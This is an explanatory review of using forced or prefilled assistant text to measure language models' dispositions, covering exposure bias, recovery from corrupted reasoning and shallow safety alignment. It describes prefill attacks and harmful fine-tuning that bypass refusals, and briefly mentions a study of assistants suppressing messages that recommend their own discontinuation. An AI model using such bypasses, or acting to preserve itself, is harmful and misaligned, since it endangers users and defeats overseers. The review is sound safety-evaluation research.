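# Forced assistant text as evidence of a language model's own dispositions

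## Forced text, activations and dispositions: the basic concepts

A large language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers turn the network into a chat model by training it further on conversations, so that it writes the assistant's replies to a user. The network receives the whole conversation, including its own replies, as one string of tokens. Whoever runs the software can therefore write the assistant's side too, and researchers often do. They insert a lie, a confession or the first words of a harmful answer in place of the model's reply, then record the network's internal state or let it continue writing. Forced text is assistant text supplied from outside the model, whether a whole response or only its beginning.

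Researchers usually run such an experiment to learn what the model would do on its own, such as whether it would lie to a user or help build a weapon. Its reaction to words that somebody else wrote is indirect evidence of this. That evidence is sometimes good and sometimes close to worthless, depending on a few facts about how these networks compute.

### How a chat model writes

Before the model writes anything, software lays the conversation out in a fixed template, with markers that show whose turn it is. Call everything up to the start of the assistant's reply the prompt, x. The network runs over x and produces one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token, y₁. The software appends y₁ to the sequence, the network computes new probabilities, the routine draws y₂, and the loop continues until it draws the token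 that ends the turn. The probability of a whole response y of n tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula and describes the model as moving through states. The state is the prompt plus the words so far, the action is the next token, and each action creates the next state. Since no factor in the product exceeds 1, a response can never be more probable than its opening. If a model begins its reply to some request with "Sure" once in a thousand tries, the probabilities of all the replies that begin with "Sure" add up to one thousandth.

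### Teacher forcing and prefilling

Teacher forcing means running a model over a fixed text token by token, regardless of which tokens it would have chosen. It began as a training method. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) traces it to work by Jordan in 1986 and by Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is still the standard way to train language models on example text. At each position, the network predicts the next token from the actual preceding tokens in the text, not from its own earlier predictions. A mask inside the network prevents each position from using later tokens, so one parallel pass over the text can produce the predictions for every position.

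Without the training update, the same pass can be used to measure what the network predicts. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind, in which the tester joins a question to a prewritten answer and checks what the network predicts at each position of the answer. Those predictions are easy to misread because the network's preferred fifth token follows the tester's first four tokens rather than its own. The network's preferred tokens, strung together, may therefore not form a sentence it would ever write.

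A prefill fixes only the start of a response. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) define this formally. Someone sets the first k tokens of the response, and the model draws token k + 1 from its probabilities given the prompt and those k tokens, then continues freely. They study prefills as a way of getting harmful answers out of models that mostly refuse when asked directly. In terms of the product formula, a prefill replaces the first k draws, so the model's probabilities for those k tokens have no effect on the response.

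### Replaying a response reproduces its activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally at each token and layer. With the model's weights fixed, the activations at a given position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The network has no separate record of whether it generated a token or received it from outside. So if a researcher saves a prompt and the model's answer, then later runs both through the model by teacher forcing, the activations are the same as when the model first wrote the answer, up to numerical noise.

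In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this by machine for an inference engine, the software that runs a model. They showed that, given stated assumptions about the low-level hardware routines, the logits depend only on the token history, and every stored intermediate value equals what a fresh run over the same tokens would give. They also tested this by having a model generate a response, feeding the prompt and successively longer pieces of that response to a second copy of the engine, and comparing the logits bit by bit. Their engine matched in all 384 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The widely used engine vLLM, in its default mode, matched in 53.

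A bitwise test fails on the smallest rounding difference, so vLLM's poor result doesn't mean its errors are large. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and an inference engine changes that order with its workload. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 0.0008 nats per token between a standard inference engine and the software that trains the same model. The gap is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Single tokens can differ by more. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) includes a few whose log probability differed by nearly 1.0 between two engines, a factor of about 2.7 in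 probability. Such differences will barely affect an average over many responses, but they might affect an argument that rests on a measurement at one token.

Attempts to check that companies serve the model they advertise provide evidence about the activations themselves. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a provider sent compressed activations along with the text, and a verifier replayed the text to compare activations. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits had so much more effect than ordinary noise that two tokens could be enough to tell them apart almost perfectly. The paper also cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with the sampler always taking the top token, gave 80 different outputs, because rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranked first and the texts diverged from there. A replay can't diverge this way because its tokens are fixed.

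Karvonen and colleagues point out a limit of such checks that also applies here. A dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the real model over it, and submit activations that match perfectly. They call the match a proof of "reconstructability", which leaves open whether the model's own sampling produced the text. Activations on forced text are real activations of the model, and they show how it processes that text.

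So whether forcing distorts anything depends on which text the researcher forces and whether the context still contains everything that would have led the model to write it. In one common shortcut, a researcher instructs a model to lie, collects the lies, deletes the instruction and replays each lie after the bare question. The model wrote every word of the response, but the prompt has changed, so the activations may no longer match the original ones, and the network is now processing a falsehood that nothing in the conversation called for.

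Reasoning models raise the same difficulty because they write a long reasoning trace before the answer, and the answer depends on it. A researcher who keeps the answer but discards the trace removes part of what caused the answer. How much this matters will vary with the behaviour. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sampled 32 responses per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, on four open models, and checked whether the majority of responses refused. The result changed for between 3% and 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Losing the trace probably affects refusal less than some other behaviours, because these models tend to settle early on whether to refuse. I would expect a larger effect on answers that depend on a plan or calculation in the trace.

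### On-policy and off-policy text

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule by which an agent picks its actions. A language model's policy is its set of next-token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues call training text on-policy if it was sampled from the current model and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. That definition works well for training methods, but a definition by likelihood is better for measurement, because the network has no access to where its tokens came from. Under this definition, text is on-policy if the model sampled it, or plausibly could have sampled it, in that context, and off-policy if the model would be unlikely to produce it there. Text typed by a person is therefore on-policy if it exactly matches what the model would have produced, while a sentence the model wrote may be far off-policy when pasted under a different question.

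The distinction is one of degree, and two quantities help to measure it. The surprisal of a token is the negative log probability that the model gave to it before reading it:

S = −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token before any token arrives, and it sums over the whole vocabulary:

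H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses the fact that when a model samples from its own probabilities, the expected surprisal of the next token equals the entropy. If a model gives 90% to one token and 10% to another, its entropy is 0.33 nats, and over many samples the surprisal also averages 0.33 nats. If a researcher always forces the 10% token, the surprisal is 2.30 nats every time, about seven times that average. Surprisal that stays well above entropy is therefore a sign of off-policy text. Low surprisal is weaker evidence that the model produced the text itself, because a famous quotation that the model has memorised has low surprisal whoever typed it.

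### Probes and counterfactual probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement is deceptive. Ri and colleagues trained one on the model's own responses to predict, from the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

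Many other probes are trained on forced text. These probes are one form of counterfactual probing, the practice of using forced text to infer, from activations or continuations, how a model would act in a case it did not choose. An experimenter can also do this without a probe in the technical sense, for example by prefilling "Yes, I copied the files" and reading what the model writes next.

### Dispositions and conditional tendencies

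*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's propensities as its systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, and distinguishes them from its capabilities, which are what it is able to do. Forced text requires a further distinction between two kinds of propensity, dispositions and conditional tendencies. A disposition is how likely a model is to behave in a given way when it writes the whole response itself. A conditional tendency is how likely it is to behave that way once certain words are already in its response. Zhao and colleagues similarly separate how often a model reaches a given prefix from what it tends to do after reaching it.

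For a harmful request, split the possible replies into those that open by complying and those that do not:

P(harm) = P(complies at the start) × P(harm, given that start) + P(any other start) × P(harm, given another start)

For simplicity, the two invented models in this example give harmful answers only after a compliant opening, so the second half of the sum is zero.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
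| Opens by complying, unforced | 0.1% | 5% |
| Gives a harmful answer after such an opening | 60% | 10% |
| Gives a harmful answer, unforced | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Harmful answers per million requests | 600 | 5,000 |

A prefill test supplies the compliant opening and measures the second row, where A is six times worse than B. When the models write their own openings, B does harm about eight times as often as A. The test does not measure the first row, where the two models differ by a factor of fifty. Its measurement of the second row is still correct, and would be the right one to use for an attacker who can write the opening himself.

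Teacher forcing can recover some of what is missing. One pass over an opening gives the probability of each token, and the product of these is the probability of the opening. But a model can start to comply in many different wordings, so adding up the probabilities of a few gives only a lower bound on the first row.

The simplifying assumption also affects the comparison. If model A gave a harmful answer in 1% of the replies that it opened in some other way, its unforced rate would rise from 0.06% to about 1.06%, above B's, and a test with a compliant prefill would not detect the increase.

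The example treats the forced opening as equivalent to one that the model wrote, which may be wrong. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models process unexpected prefills differently from their own words, and they conclude that behaviour after a prefill is not the same as natural behaviour. If so, the 60% in the second row, measured after an inserted "Sure, here is how", may differ from the rate on the rare occasions when model A opens that way on its own.

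### Why researchers use forced text anyway

The behaviours that worry people most are often too rare to study by waiting for them to occur. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines misconduct such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends its own discontinuation. The researchers' first scenarios typically produced no cases. They kept to the models' own responses and reworked the scenarios until some misconduct appeared, eventually collecting over 600,000 samples from 23 models. As they explain, when a scenario is tuned until misconduct appears, the measured rate is partly due to luck. The rate will therefore tend to fall after almost any later change, and researchers may wrongly credit that change for the drop.

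A tester needs about 5,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unforced harmful answer from model A, but two or three are usually enough after a compliant prefill. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, and calls naive sampling computationally infeasible in that range. At one in a billion, the same 95% chance would take three billion responses. Examples for training probes can also be hard to find. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), labelled conversations are scarce for the very concepts people most want to monitor, and the usual remedy is to have another language model write them.

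Forced text also lets an experimenter change one thing while holding everything else fixed. Freely sampled responses differ in length, wording and topic all at once, so a probe that separates honest from dishonest ones may be detecting any of these differences instead of honesty. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this with a single token. They kept a context constant, appended tokens to which the model had assigned higher or lower probability, and measured its entropy afterwards, so any difference in entropy had to come from the appended token.

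Processing forced text also takes less compute than having the model write its own. Writing takes one pass through the network per token, while a single pass covers a finished text of ordinary length. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times in practice. A laboratory can also reuse one set of stored texts on every model it compares. Prefilling saves less, because the model still has to write the rest of the response.

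## Exposure bias: how errors build up away from familiar text

Unfamiliar context was a problem for text generators well before chat models existed, in roughly the opposite form from the one that forced text creates. Researchers trained the generators by teacher forcing on sentences that people had written, then ran them on their own output. A captioning network, for example, was trained to predict the sixth word of a caption from five correct words, but in use it predicted that word from five of its own. If one of those was wrong, it had to continue from a context that its training might never have contained. This mismatch between the contexts a model learns from and the contexts it runs on is called exposure bias. How much it matters depends on whether a small departure from familiar text stays small or grows, and so does how far we can trust a model's continuation of somebody else's words.

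### Training on human words, running on the model's own

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that errors of this kind can pile up quickly along a sequence. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own words into the training context. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) gives the rule compactly. If yₜ is the human token at some position and ŷₜ is the token the model sampled there, the context for later predictions contains

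ỹₜ = yₜ with probability 1 − p, or ŷₜ with probability p

When p = 0, this is plain teacher forcing. During training, Bengio and colleagues gradually moved from true tokens to mostly generated ones, and they used the method in their winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest.

Scheduled sampling can teach a model bad continuations, because the target at each position is still the human token. If the human caption is "a dog on the grass" and the model samples "brown" as its second word, the model must learn to follow "a brown" with "on". Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, notes that mixing in predictions this way violates the learning framework the method starts from.

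The term "exposure bias" comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), by Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues. They had the network write sequences itself and used reinforcement learning to reward high scores on the metric later used to evaluate its output. In their view, this trained the network on the same kind of context it would meet in use. Developers now apply the same basic idea to chat models on a far larger scale.

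### How a small error rate can become a large one

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is a case of behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver has the same difficulty. The driver never left the lane, so the recordings don't show how to get back into it.

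A short derivation gives the possible cost. Let a task have T steps, and let εₜ be the chance of a mistake at step t when the context so far is one the expert would have produced. Write ε for the average of these chances, and count each bad step as a cost of 1. Now let the model run on its own output, and assume the worst, which is that every step after its first mistake is bad too. Step t can be bad only if the first mistake came at step t or earlier. The chance of that is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which can't exceed εT. Adding up T such steps gives

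expected cost ≤ T × εT = εT²

If mistakes don't affect later steps, the expected cost is ε₁ + … + ε_T = εT. Arora and colleagues use these two values as the limits on a model's regret (its extra cost compared with the expert) and credit the analysis to Ross and Bagnell (2010).

If ε = 0.01, T = 100 and the model never recovers from a mistake, step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of bad steps is about 37. Just over a third of runs have no mistakes, and the rest average about 59 bad steps. If the model repairs each mistake at once, the expected number of bad steps is 1. The upper limit, εT², is 100, which is the total number of steps, so it doesn't rule out any outcome.

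Most real cases will lie between these extremes. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a one-in-five chance of getting back on track at each later step:

| Recovery after a mistake (ε = 0.01) | Bad steps in 100 | Bad steps in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37 | 901 |
| One chance in five at each step | 4.6 | 47 |
| At once | 1 | 10 |

Even this modest recovery rate keeps the growth close to linear, because each mistake affects about five steps however long the task is. How much exposure bias matters in practice therefore depends mainly on how well models recover, which only experiments can determine, since the bound does not.

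### The dispute over whether errors accumulate

Schmidt questioned whether teacher forcing causes exposure bias. The probability of a human text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the human tokens before it, so training a network to make such text as probable as possible requires human contexts. If the network learned the distribution of human text perfectly, its own samples would look like human text and would never lead it into unfamiliar contexts. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure of generalisation, meaning that the network has learned imperfectly from a finite sample. I find this diagnosis convincing, and it suggests that better models should suffer less, though it doesn't show how much any particular model suffers.

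He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tried to measure the harm directly. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia, then gave it the first 20 words of an article and a prefix of 20 to 60 more words, taken either from the article or from the model's own output. The model then wrote the next 20 words. If errors accumulate, it should write worse after its own prefix, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer. On automatic scores, real prefixes improved the continuation by about 1% at most, and the gap didn't grow with length. Human raters scored quality from 0 to 5, giving 3.74 after real 20-word prefixes and 3.72 after the model's own. With 60-word prefixes, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted its context differed by about 3%, with no clear trend as the prefix got longer.

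Their tests with damaged prefixes are closer to forced text. In one, they treated a large model as the source of "true" text and trained a smaller one on its samples, to compare the smaller model's next-word probabilities with the correct ones. The small model's probabilities were at most about 3% further from the correct ones after its own prefixes than after true prefixes, but nearly 90% further after true prefixes with the words shuffled. So text that the model would never have written did far more damage than the model's own mistakes. When He and colleagues let the model continue from a shuffled prefix and scored only what came later, the damage shrank steadily, which they called self-recovery.

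They acknowledge that their measures are only proxies. A model that ignored its context entirely would pass every one of these tests.

Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from the first 50 tokens up to a length of 512. At each step, they compared its probabilities with those of an expert, a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew nearly with the square of the length. With ordinary sampling, the total error was 39% higher than it would have been without accumulation. When the model always chose its most probable token, the excess was 61%, and the model fell into loops of repeated text. More random sampling reduced the excess to 25% without any change to the model.

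The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions. An excess of 39% is small compared with the worst case, in which total error would be hundreds of times what it would be without accumulation. The excess also grew roughly in proportion to length. If it reached 39% at around 500 tokens, it would have been about 5% at 60 tokens, the longest prefix in He and colleagues' main test. That isn't far from the 1% to 3% they measured with different methods. Most likely, errors in these small models did accumulate, but slowly, and 60 tokens was too short to show it.

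The 39% also warrants some caution. The expert was itself a language model, so its probabilities may be poor in strange contexts. The bound also assumes a loss of at most 1 per step, while the log ratio of two probabilities has no upper limit, so the measured near-quadratic growth doesn't strictly confirm the theorem.

Arora and colleagues found that a model's score on fixed text was a poor guide to what it did when it generated its own. Perplexity, the standard score for language models, comes from teacher forcing on held-out text. It correlated almost perfectly with the average error per step on human contexts (0.9997), but only weakly with the error per token that the model accumulated when it generated its own text (0.40).

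### A model's past errors and its later accuracy

A chat model's context can contain a long record of its own answers, some of which will be wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how such a record affects later answers. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words with integer values. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its value and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

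Most of the models tested first were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If a model's accuracy is p on every turn and it doesn't correct itself, its chance of getting t turns in a row right is pᵗ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns. At 99% accuracy, that takes about 69 turns. The models did much worse than this because their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

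The decline could come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with forced text that had a chosen error rate. Even with a completely correct history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does matter. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

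The mechanism probably differs from the one that worried people in 2015. A list of wrong sums may make another wrong sum the most likely continuation without confusing the network, just as a few worked examples in a prompt lead a model to give the same kind of answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest this link, and it would explain why larger models, which are better at picking up patterns from context, are affected too. An error inserted in forced text can therefore affect later behaviour by setting an example as well as by being unfamiliar.

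The paper describes the effect as a reaction to the model's own mistakes, but in this experiment the researchers wrote the mistakes. The experiment measures the model's accuracy given a history with a certain number of errors. A model that is nearly perfect after a correct history will seldom produce a history full of errors on such an easy task, so even if the effect is large in the test, it may be rare in use. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning beyond artificial tasks, on established tests of AI agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

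Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, by contrast, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have pushed them towards solving the task rather than continuing the pattern. Another possible reason is that the software deletes old reasoning traces between turns, and the new traces did not refer to previous answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

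### Recovery from corrupted reasoning

A reasoning trace is a harder test, because the model has to continue from the damaged text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open models and disrupted them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven kinds of disruption, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. Each model then continued each of its own disrupted traces eight times. In most conditions, the models still answered nearly all problems correctly in at least five of the eight attempts. Early disruptions did more harm, and the smallest model recovered worst.

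Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt, but the share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Even a correct step from another model could prompt doubt. In one example the model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. So a model can reach the same answer as before while writing quite different text.

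An inserted wrong step made the rest of the trace about 16% longer, while a Wikipedia paragraph made it about 160% longer (medians of the nine models' averages). Paraphrasing the existing trace made the rest shorter. It removed the expressions of doubt, the models continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than under any other disruption. The paraphrased reasoning was still correct, so wording alone can change what a model does next.

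von Recum and colleagues also let one model continue a disrupted trace that another had begun. The table shows the percentage of problems on which most continuations were correct:

| Model that continued the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
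| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

On problems that all of these models can solve, changing which model wrote the earlier reasoning moves accuracy by about three points at most, while changing the model that continues it can move accuracy by more than thirty. But the models reason in similar styles, so a trace from one may be only mildly off-policy for another.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much weaker recovery. They prefilled the start of a model's reasoning with a thought that was wrong, uninformative, or about a different question, then let the model continue. In the worst case, the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The same models could usually identify an irrelevant thought when asked directly. After short irrelevant thoughts, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and the smallest scored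 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures closely, and in 28 of them the model had carried on with the wrong topic. In nearly all of the failures the model corrected itself, but on a detail of the irrelevant problem.

The position and amount of inserted text probably explain most of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues always left some of the model's own work in place and, apart from the paraphrase, changed only one step. Yang and colleagues supplied everything from the first word, in some cases a complete argument with a final answer. The milder experiment by von Recum and colleagues also shows signs of the same weakness. When they inserted the start of an unrelated trace 10% of the way into logic problems, adding the word "Wait" raised the success rate by 20.5 points on average, so the rate without it must have been below 80%.

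Yang and colleagues took the irrelevant thoughts they used from models of the same family working on other questions. The style was therefore familiar, but the models still failed to return to the original question. Text in a familiar style may even be harder to recover from than obvious nonsense, because it doesn't look out of place.

A model can reach the right answer without correcting the errors in its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that often gave the right final answer even though an injected error had corrupted their reasoning trace. A researcher who judged such a model by its trace alone would underestimate how well it had recovered.

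### When the inserted text is the unfamiliar part

Developers now train chat models partly on responses sampled from the models themselves. Zhao and colleagues point out that this on-policy training improves a model on the prefixes it actually reaches, while training on outside text may not correct errors that occur only on those prefixes. On-policy training therefore reduces the original form of exposure bias, because in ordinary use the model continues the kind of text it practised on. The mismatch now arises when a researcher inserts a sentence. Safety training has a similar gap, because a model that nearly always refuses in its first words gets little practice at stopping after a compliant opening.

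He et al. saw an early version of this reversal. In the set-up where a large model's samples served as the "true" text, they also tested a generator trained without teacher forcing. It learned by competing against a second network that tried to tell its output from those samples. In most measurements, the generator's next-word probabilities were closer to the large model's after prefixes the generator had written than after prefixes the large model had written.

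Text from an earlier version of a model can be unfamiliar to the final version. In *Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version wrote the first half of a response and the final version completed it. With eight or more attempts per problem, this method solved more hard problems than the final version did alone. The earlier version reached useful starting points that the final version rarely reached itself but could continue from well. A forced prefix can therefore reveal something a model is able to do but rarely does on its own.

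The same paper contains a bound that makes the measurement problem more precise. Suppose that prefixes come from some other writer, such as an older model, and let Kⱼ be the average KL divergence between the writer's and the model's next-token probabilities at position j, taken over the writer's prefixes. After t tokens, the two distributions of prefixes differ by at most

√(½ × (K₁ + … + Kₜ))

in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. If a researcher then records how often a behaviour follows these prefixes, the rate can't differ from the rate after the model's own prefixes by more than this. With a divergence of 0.02 nats per token, the limit is 50 percentage points after 25 tokens and 100 points after 100 tokens, where it guarantees nothing.

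The limit is loose, since even a divergence of 0.0008 nats per token, about the gap between two programs running the same model, allows a difference of 10 points after 25 tokens. Still, it shows why small differences in style can add up over a long insertion, and why a short prefix that closely matches the model's own writing is safer.

The analogy with exposure bias is weaker in other respects. The captioning networks of 2015 learned from a narrow set of correct examples, but pretraining exposes a chat model to arguments, mistakes and lies by all kinds of writers. False statements are therefore familiar to the model, but it may be new for one to appear in the assistant's turn, after a prompt the model would have answered differently. The model can often continue sensibly from there, but it may be relying on what it learned in pretraining about how such texts continue, rather than on the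 habits it learned as an assistant. If so, a fluent and consistent continuation does not prove that the model is behaving as it normally would.

The recovery experiments also used problems with one correct answer, such as sums and logic problems, which a capable model can reach from many different starting points. Whether a model would admit to a mistake has no such fixed answer, so good recovery in mathematics doesn't imply that a disposition will persist after an insertion.

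Recovery can also mislead, because a model that writes "Wait, that's not right" after a researcher inserts a false claim will appear honest, even though it might have stood by a false claim of its own. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Models that had reasoned their way to a wrong answer unaided still rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5, against 4.87 when they were right. Yet a probe on their activations separated wrong traces from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models detect their errors without expressing them, although the probe may partly have been detecting how hard the question was. Either way, the models expressed little doubt about their own mistakes, whereas those in von Recum and colleagues' study often began to question the text within a few sentences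 of an insertion.

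## How deep into a response safety training reaches

In the recovery experiments, a model that went wrong could often recover because the problem had a right answer. A model has less to guide it back once a response contains the first lines of a harmful answer, because both the request and the text so far make a harmful continuation more likely. Whether the model stops depends on what it learned to do at that point during safety training, the stage at which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. Research since 2024 suggests that this training mostly affects the first few words of a response.

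### Where a chat model differs from its base model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) stated the idea in its usual form in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families with their base models, which were pretrained but had not yet learned to refuse. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model opened with a single refusal phrase in 96.7%.

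To find where in a response the training had changed the models, the researchers needed full-length harmful answers, which the chat models would not write. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied one for each instruction. They then ran each chat model and its base model over these answers by teacher forcing and measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every position k:

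Dₖ = Σ p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log [p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and Dₖ is zero where the two models make identical predictions. In both model families, Dₖ was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

Only the first point on their curve describes something the chat model would do by itself. At k = 1 the context is just the prompt, but from k = 2 onwards it contains words that the chat model would almost never have written. A low value at k = 100 therefore describes a conditional tendency, namely that the chat model predicts roughly what its base model would when it is already far into a harmful answer written by someone else. Qi and colleagues also describe the early peak as most of the KL "budget" of safety training. Strictly,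 dividing the total divergence between two models by position requires averaging over the chat model's own responses, which on these prompts are nearly all refusals.

### What a few forced words can do

If safety training mainly changed the opening of a response, giving a base model a suitable opening should have much of the same effect. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling base models' responses with refusal openings. With nothing prefilled, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The most effective of five openings reduced that to 2.1%, and the least effective to 16.4%. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Lengthening a two-word opening to three words cut Llama's rate from 16.4% to 5.4%.

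These base models had no safety training, but their training data included plenty of text in which a response that starts as a refusal continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve a low rate of harm just by making the model likely to open with a refusal, without changing how it continues after the opening. Qi and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a₁ is the first token of a harmful answer to a prompt x and a₂…ₙ is the rest. If training sets p(a₁ | x) to 0 but leaves p(a₂…ₙ | x, a₁) at 1, the model never produces the whole answer on its own, but anyone who supplies a₁ is certain to get the rest.

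Llama-2-7B-Chat was partway to this extreme. When the researchers forced the first tokens of harmful answers and let the model continue, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens. Some restraint might have survived, since 43% of responses were still harmless after forty tokens. But some of these were probably just weak answers, because the base model, with no safety training and nothing forced, also failed to give a harmful answer in 31% of cases.

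Fine-tuning that weakened the chat model's safety training gave similar evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens' probabilities and a much weaker penalty on changes to later ones, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

### Why training changes later positions so little

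Developers mainly use three methods for safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own responses and learns from scores that reflect human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

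Qi and colleagues have a simple explanation for why supervised training and reinforcement learning do little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't naturally write one that gives half of a harmful answer and then stops, so supervised training includes no examples of this. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach it, because the model might produce a harmful answer during training and receive a low score. But once the model reliably refuses, it almost never starts such an answer, so it is almost never penalized for one.

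Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, made the argument about reinforcement learning exact. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Young proved that position t contributes to the training signal only as far as the choice of token there changes hₜ. The size of that contribution is at most proportional to the square root of

Iₜ = E[(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)²]

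If the first k tokens determine whether a response will be harmful, Iₜ is zero at every later position, so those positions get no training signal.

A two-step example with invented numbers connects this theorem to Qi and colleagues' explanation. Suppose a model begins a response compliantly with probability q, and the second token then determines whether harm follows, which it does 95% of the time. Then I₁ = 0.9025 × q(1 − q) and I₂ = 0.0475 × q. Early in training, with q = 0.5, these are 0.226 and 0.024, so the first token gets most of the signal. Later, with q = 0.001, they are about 0.0009 and 0.00005. The second token still affects the outcome after a compliant start, but the model so rarely makes one that it learns almost nothing about what to do next.

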